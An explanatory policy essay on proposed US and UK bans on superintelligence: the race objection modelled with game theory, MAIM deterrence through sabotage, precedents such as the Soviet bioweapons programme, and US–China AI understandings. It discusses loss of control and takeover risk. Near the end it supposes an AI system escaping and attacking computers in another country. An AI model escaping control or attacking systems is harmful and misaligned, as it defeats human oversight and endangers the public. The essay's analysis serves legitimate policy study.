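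AlphaFold is not a superintelligence under either bill, because it does one thing and can't overpower anyone. But it might have one of the American bill's precursor characteristics. A tool that predicts the shapes of proteins could help somebody design a toxin, and "uplift" seems to require only that it helps. ControlAI's wording is better here because it refers to designing a weapon "independently", which AlphaFold can't do. If Casar doesn't want his bill to cover medical research, he could use that word too.

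The sponsors' change from "match" to "exceed" could matter a great deal to the secret start-up, whose founders have agreed to build AGI. Under the "match" definition, trying to match human ability across a broad range of tasks would count as trying to build superintelligence, and the founders could go to prison for it. Under the "exceed" definition, their lawyer could argue that they only wanted to match people. The pause wouldn't help the prosecution because the founders use so little computing power. In Britain, they would be guilty if they were working on AI that does its own research, but probably not if they were looking for a better design by hand. ControlAI's inspectors have no right to enter a private home, where a dozen people with a few rented computers might well be working.

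### How politicians and the public have responded

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Los Angeles Times said that it faced long odds in a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much milder rules for AI. According to Common Dreams, the sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win back both chambers. Any bill that hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

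Even some groups that worry about superintelligence withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the problem seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He meant AI in general, which he had just renamed "super intelligence". The new name would not change what the bill prohibits, because a court would follow the definition in the statute. But it could make the bill harder to explain to voters. If they hear a cancer-screening program called "super intelligence", they may think a ban on superintelligence would prohibit it.

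The same confusion could affect opinion polls. In the Future of Life Institute's American poll of October 2025, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Campaigners can fairly cite this as support for a moratorium, or for licensing with a very strict standard. It is weaker evidence for the Sanders–Casar ban, which would continue even after scientists agreed. The poll was taken before Trump changed the word's meaning in government documents. A later poll that didn't define "superintelligence" might measure opinions about chatbots.

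The British government has declined to back ControlAI's bill. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and a bill from a backbench MP seldom becomes law without its help.

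## Whether rival countries would keep to a ban

A British or American ban would stop British or American developers, but developers elsewhere could carry on. This objection doesn't assume that superintelligence is safe. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would both rather nobody built it. If China stops, the United States can gain a lasting military advantage by continuing. If China continues, the United States has to continue too or risk ending up at China's mercy. The United States therefore does better by continuing in either case, and China can reason the same way. A treaty may not help, because a country that cheated successfully would already have a superintelligence when the others found out, so the ban would only have given it the lead and the others couldn't punish it.

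The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. As Roussel and colleagues recount, AEI gave the example of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap goes from general intelligence to autonomous action and then to self-improving systems, according to TechNode (2025).

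Wu's speech on 24 September 2025 shows that one of China's largest technology companies is openly trying to build superintelligence. He gave it four weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, not shortly after it as Roussel and colleagues write, so it doesn't show a Chinese company ignoring the call to stop.

It is less clear whether China as a whole is racing. Brookings, another think tank, finds that Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient and getting people to use them than about reaching AGI first. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba planned to spend over three years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. But China's present priorities are weak evidence of what it would do if American companies stopped, because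 catching up would then be much easier.

Supporters of a ban accept that rivals could keep building if only one country stopped. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament" and says that no plan can prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. It argues for an international ban with inspections, which would last only if the main powers preferred keeping it to breaking it.

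### When stopping is in a country's interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when that would be true. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. However, the mathematics is simple enough to check.

The players are two countries, and one may be ahead of the other. Each chooses to race or to pause. A country that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. If its rival does so, it scores $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. At $W=1$ the winner takes everything, and at $W=0$ the loser does just as well. If either country loses control, both score $-C$. A country's expected score is

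$$U = P_{\text{win}}\,[\,s-(1-s)C\,] + P_{\text{lose}}\,[\,s'(1-W)-(1-s')C\,]$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the country would keep control of its own superintelligence, and $s'$ is the same chance for its rival. This chance is 100% for a country that pauses and 85% for one that races. Racing also makes a country more likely to finish first.

The paper keeps the risk from racing at 15% and varies how bad a catastrophe would be. The table below instead fixes how bad a catastrophe would be and varies the risk, which makes the choice easier to understand. Countries A and B are equally matched, so each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, close to the 82% that the paper's formula gives for equal rivals in its basic case. A safe win is worth 100 points, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −400. The scores are A's, and B's are the mirror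 image.

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Both pause | A races, B pauses | A pauses, B races | Both race | A's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 60 | 4 | 27.5 | Race, whatever B does |
| 15% | 50 | 20 | −28 | −17.5 | Do the same as B |
| 30% | 50 | −40 | −76 | −85 | Pause, whatever B does |

For example, if A races alone with a 5% risk, a win is worth $0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 400 = 75$ points on average. A wins 80% of the time in this case, so its expected score is 60 points.

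At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the race objection is correct. Both countries race and get 27.5 points each, although each would get 50 if both paused. At 15%, A wants to pause if it trusts B to pause, and to race if it doesn't. Hassabis took a similar position when he said he would support a pause if everyone joined. At 30%, A should pause even if B races, because joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe from 24% to 30%, and A would lose more from that than it would gain from being more likely to win. In this example, the best choice changes at risks of about 7.5% and 23%.

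The paper's thresholds for $C$ follow the same pattern. If the two countries are equally matched, the winner takes everything and the risk of catastrophe is 15%, they can sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does. Racing helps each country less if both are less sure what it takes to build a superintelligence, and doubling the model's measure of this uncertainty lowers the second threshold from about 8.9 to about 2.2. Both thresholds also fall if losing the race is less disastrous.

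A pause is harder to keep when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. By the paper's formulas, the leader should pause once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good, but the follower should pause only once it is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower would almost certainly lose otherwise. American limits on chip sales to China could therefore make China less willing to keep to a pause, although they would also make it less likely to succeed by breaking one.

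Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. The countries choose only once, know how far apart they are, and can't choose a middle course of developing AI more carefully. The model also leaves out elections and other domestic politics. It has no third country, and they expect that adding one would make a stable moratorium less likely.

The model also uses the same estimate of the danger for both governments. If A thinks the risk is 5% and B thinks it is 30%, B will pause and A will race. One government that is confident the risk is low is enough to break the moratorium, even if it is mistaken. The paper argues that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. But US policymakers have since moved the other way. Arbel and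 Tokson point out that Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office and later published a plan called "Winning the Race".

The model's pause also differs from the ban that Miotti and Sanders want. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence later, without any risk. The paper therefore supports a temporary halt while researchers solve the control problem, and it assumes that they will solve it. Under a permanent ban, no country would ever win. If each country valued staying as it is today at 20 points and the risk were 15%, a country that broke the ban would have no competitor and could expect $0.85 \times 100 - 0.15 \times 400 = 25$ points, so it would break the ban. At a 30% risk, it would expect −50 points and would keep to the ban. Governments would therefore have to see a greater risk to keep to a permanent ban than to a temporary one, unless they valued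 the world as it is more highly than in this example.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) largely accept the race objection to a moratorium. They argue that governments would want the dangerous abilities for their armies and would have no way to check on one another, so each would fear its rivals' secret work and carry on. Officials who feared defeat might even accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

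The paper "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on threats instead of promises. If a country tried to dominate the others by building a superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, because their survival would be at risk whether or not the system stayed under control. If every government knew this, none would have much to gain by trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

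A government could start by reading the messages of a rival company's staff. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often and, if that failed, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. A country could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but construction could take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. To keep a dispute from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

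Sabotage could change the choice in the table even where governments think the risk is low. At a 5% risk, A expects 60 points from racing alone, against 50 from a joint pause. If B could halve A's chance of winning by sabotaging its project, A would expect only 30 points from racing and would do better to pause. But B can sabotage only a project it knows about. With these numbers, cheating would still be the better choice for A unless B had more than a one in three chance of discovering the project in time.

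Governments may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to a ban. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and seismographs could pick up nuclear tests. A satellite can also see a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or running AI systems that improve other AI systems. A better algorithm leaves no visible trace, and a small, secret team would give spies little to look for. Governments could therefore miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one and start a war between nuclear powers.

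Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, since one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to get into most of them. They also think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a rival's code without revealing its secrets, though they admit such systems are speculative. This answer weakens their case against a moratorium, because countries that could inspect one another well enough to decide when to attack could probably also check whether their rivals were keeping to a moratorium.

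Sabotage damaged Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors and lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. A country that bombs its rival's laboratories may therefore know less afterwards about what the rival is doing.

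Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the MAIM standoff to last for decades. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in a November 2026 essay, where he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. MAIM would at best postpone that problem.

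### What happened to earlier bans

Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent for a ban. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries outlawed cloning people. No worldwide treaty prohibits it, the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Still, nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

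The restraint on human cloning has lasted mostly because hardly anyone has had a reason to break it. A cloned baby would give a country no military or economic advantage, and most scientists shared the public's disgust. The method was also inefficient, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Governments have far more to gain from advanced AI.

One determined person can break a ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists widely condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The ban on such work survived, and the harm he did was limited to a few children. If advocates of an AI ban are right about superintelligence, one breach could kill everyone, which would make punishment afterward impossible.

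Biological weapons are a closer parallel because armies wanted them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer countries to acquire germs as a cheap substitute. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then hid much of its programme in Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of civilian medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

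In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove much until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

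The Soviet Union cheated on the germ weapons treaty because it expected a military advantage, faced no inspections and apparently suspected the Americans of cheating too, which is the behaviour the race objection predicts. Its programme also shows that a large violation can be kept secret. It probably had several times as many staff as the leading AI companies' technical workforce, which is 5,000 or so by MIRI's count, yet it stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. An AI treaty would have one advantage, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than bacteria. But the world survived the Soviet violation because nobody used the weapons in a war, and a country that secretly built a superintelligence might not be able to decide whether it was used.

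The American pause on gain-of-function research ended for a different reason. This research alters viruses so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing each proposed experiment.

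No rival country forced the US government to end its pause on funding gain-of-function research. Officials had intended the pause to last only until they had a new policy, and many virologists wanted to resume their work. When a licensing system replaced the pause, scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the danger, and no one had shown that the research was safe. The pause had applied only to federal money, so privately funded laboratories and other countries could continue throughout. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again while officials wrote stricter rules.

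An AI moratorium with a vague condition for lifting it could end the same way. MIRI's demand for many years of success in solving alignment problems would be harder to satisfy by setting up a new review committee, but it would also keep companies waiting longer, giving them more reason to lobby against it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News'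 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If they negotiated a ban on superintelligence, they would first have to agree whether the word meant something more than ordinary AI.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

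Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. They also haven't explained what counts as a major operation, how much involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions but is less formal.

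Both understandings restrict how armies use AI without requiring either country to build less capable systems. Governments also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge of their weapons. The understandings therefore show that the two countries can recognise a shared danger, but they provide little evidence that either would give up an advantage to avoid it.

Xi's public language is somewhat closer to the campaigners'. He told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but that isn't an offer to stop building it. On the day of their meeting, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United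 States opposed and wouldn't allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). An international ban on superintelligence would be a regulation of this kind.

Meanwhile the competition has become harsher. On 16 November the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the model's terms, the American government is trying to widen its lead,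 and Bessent's remark suggests that it fears falling behind more than losing control.

The new channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before the victim retaliated. Shared testing methods might also help the two governments agree more closely on how great the danger is, and a moratorium would need both to consider it high. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but none of their agreements up to then limited how capable either country's AI could become.
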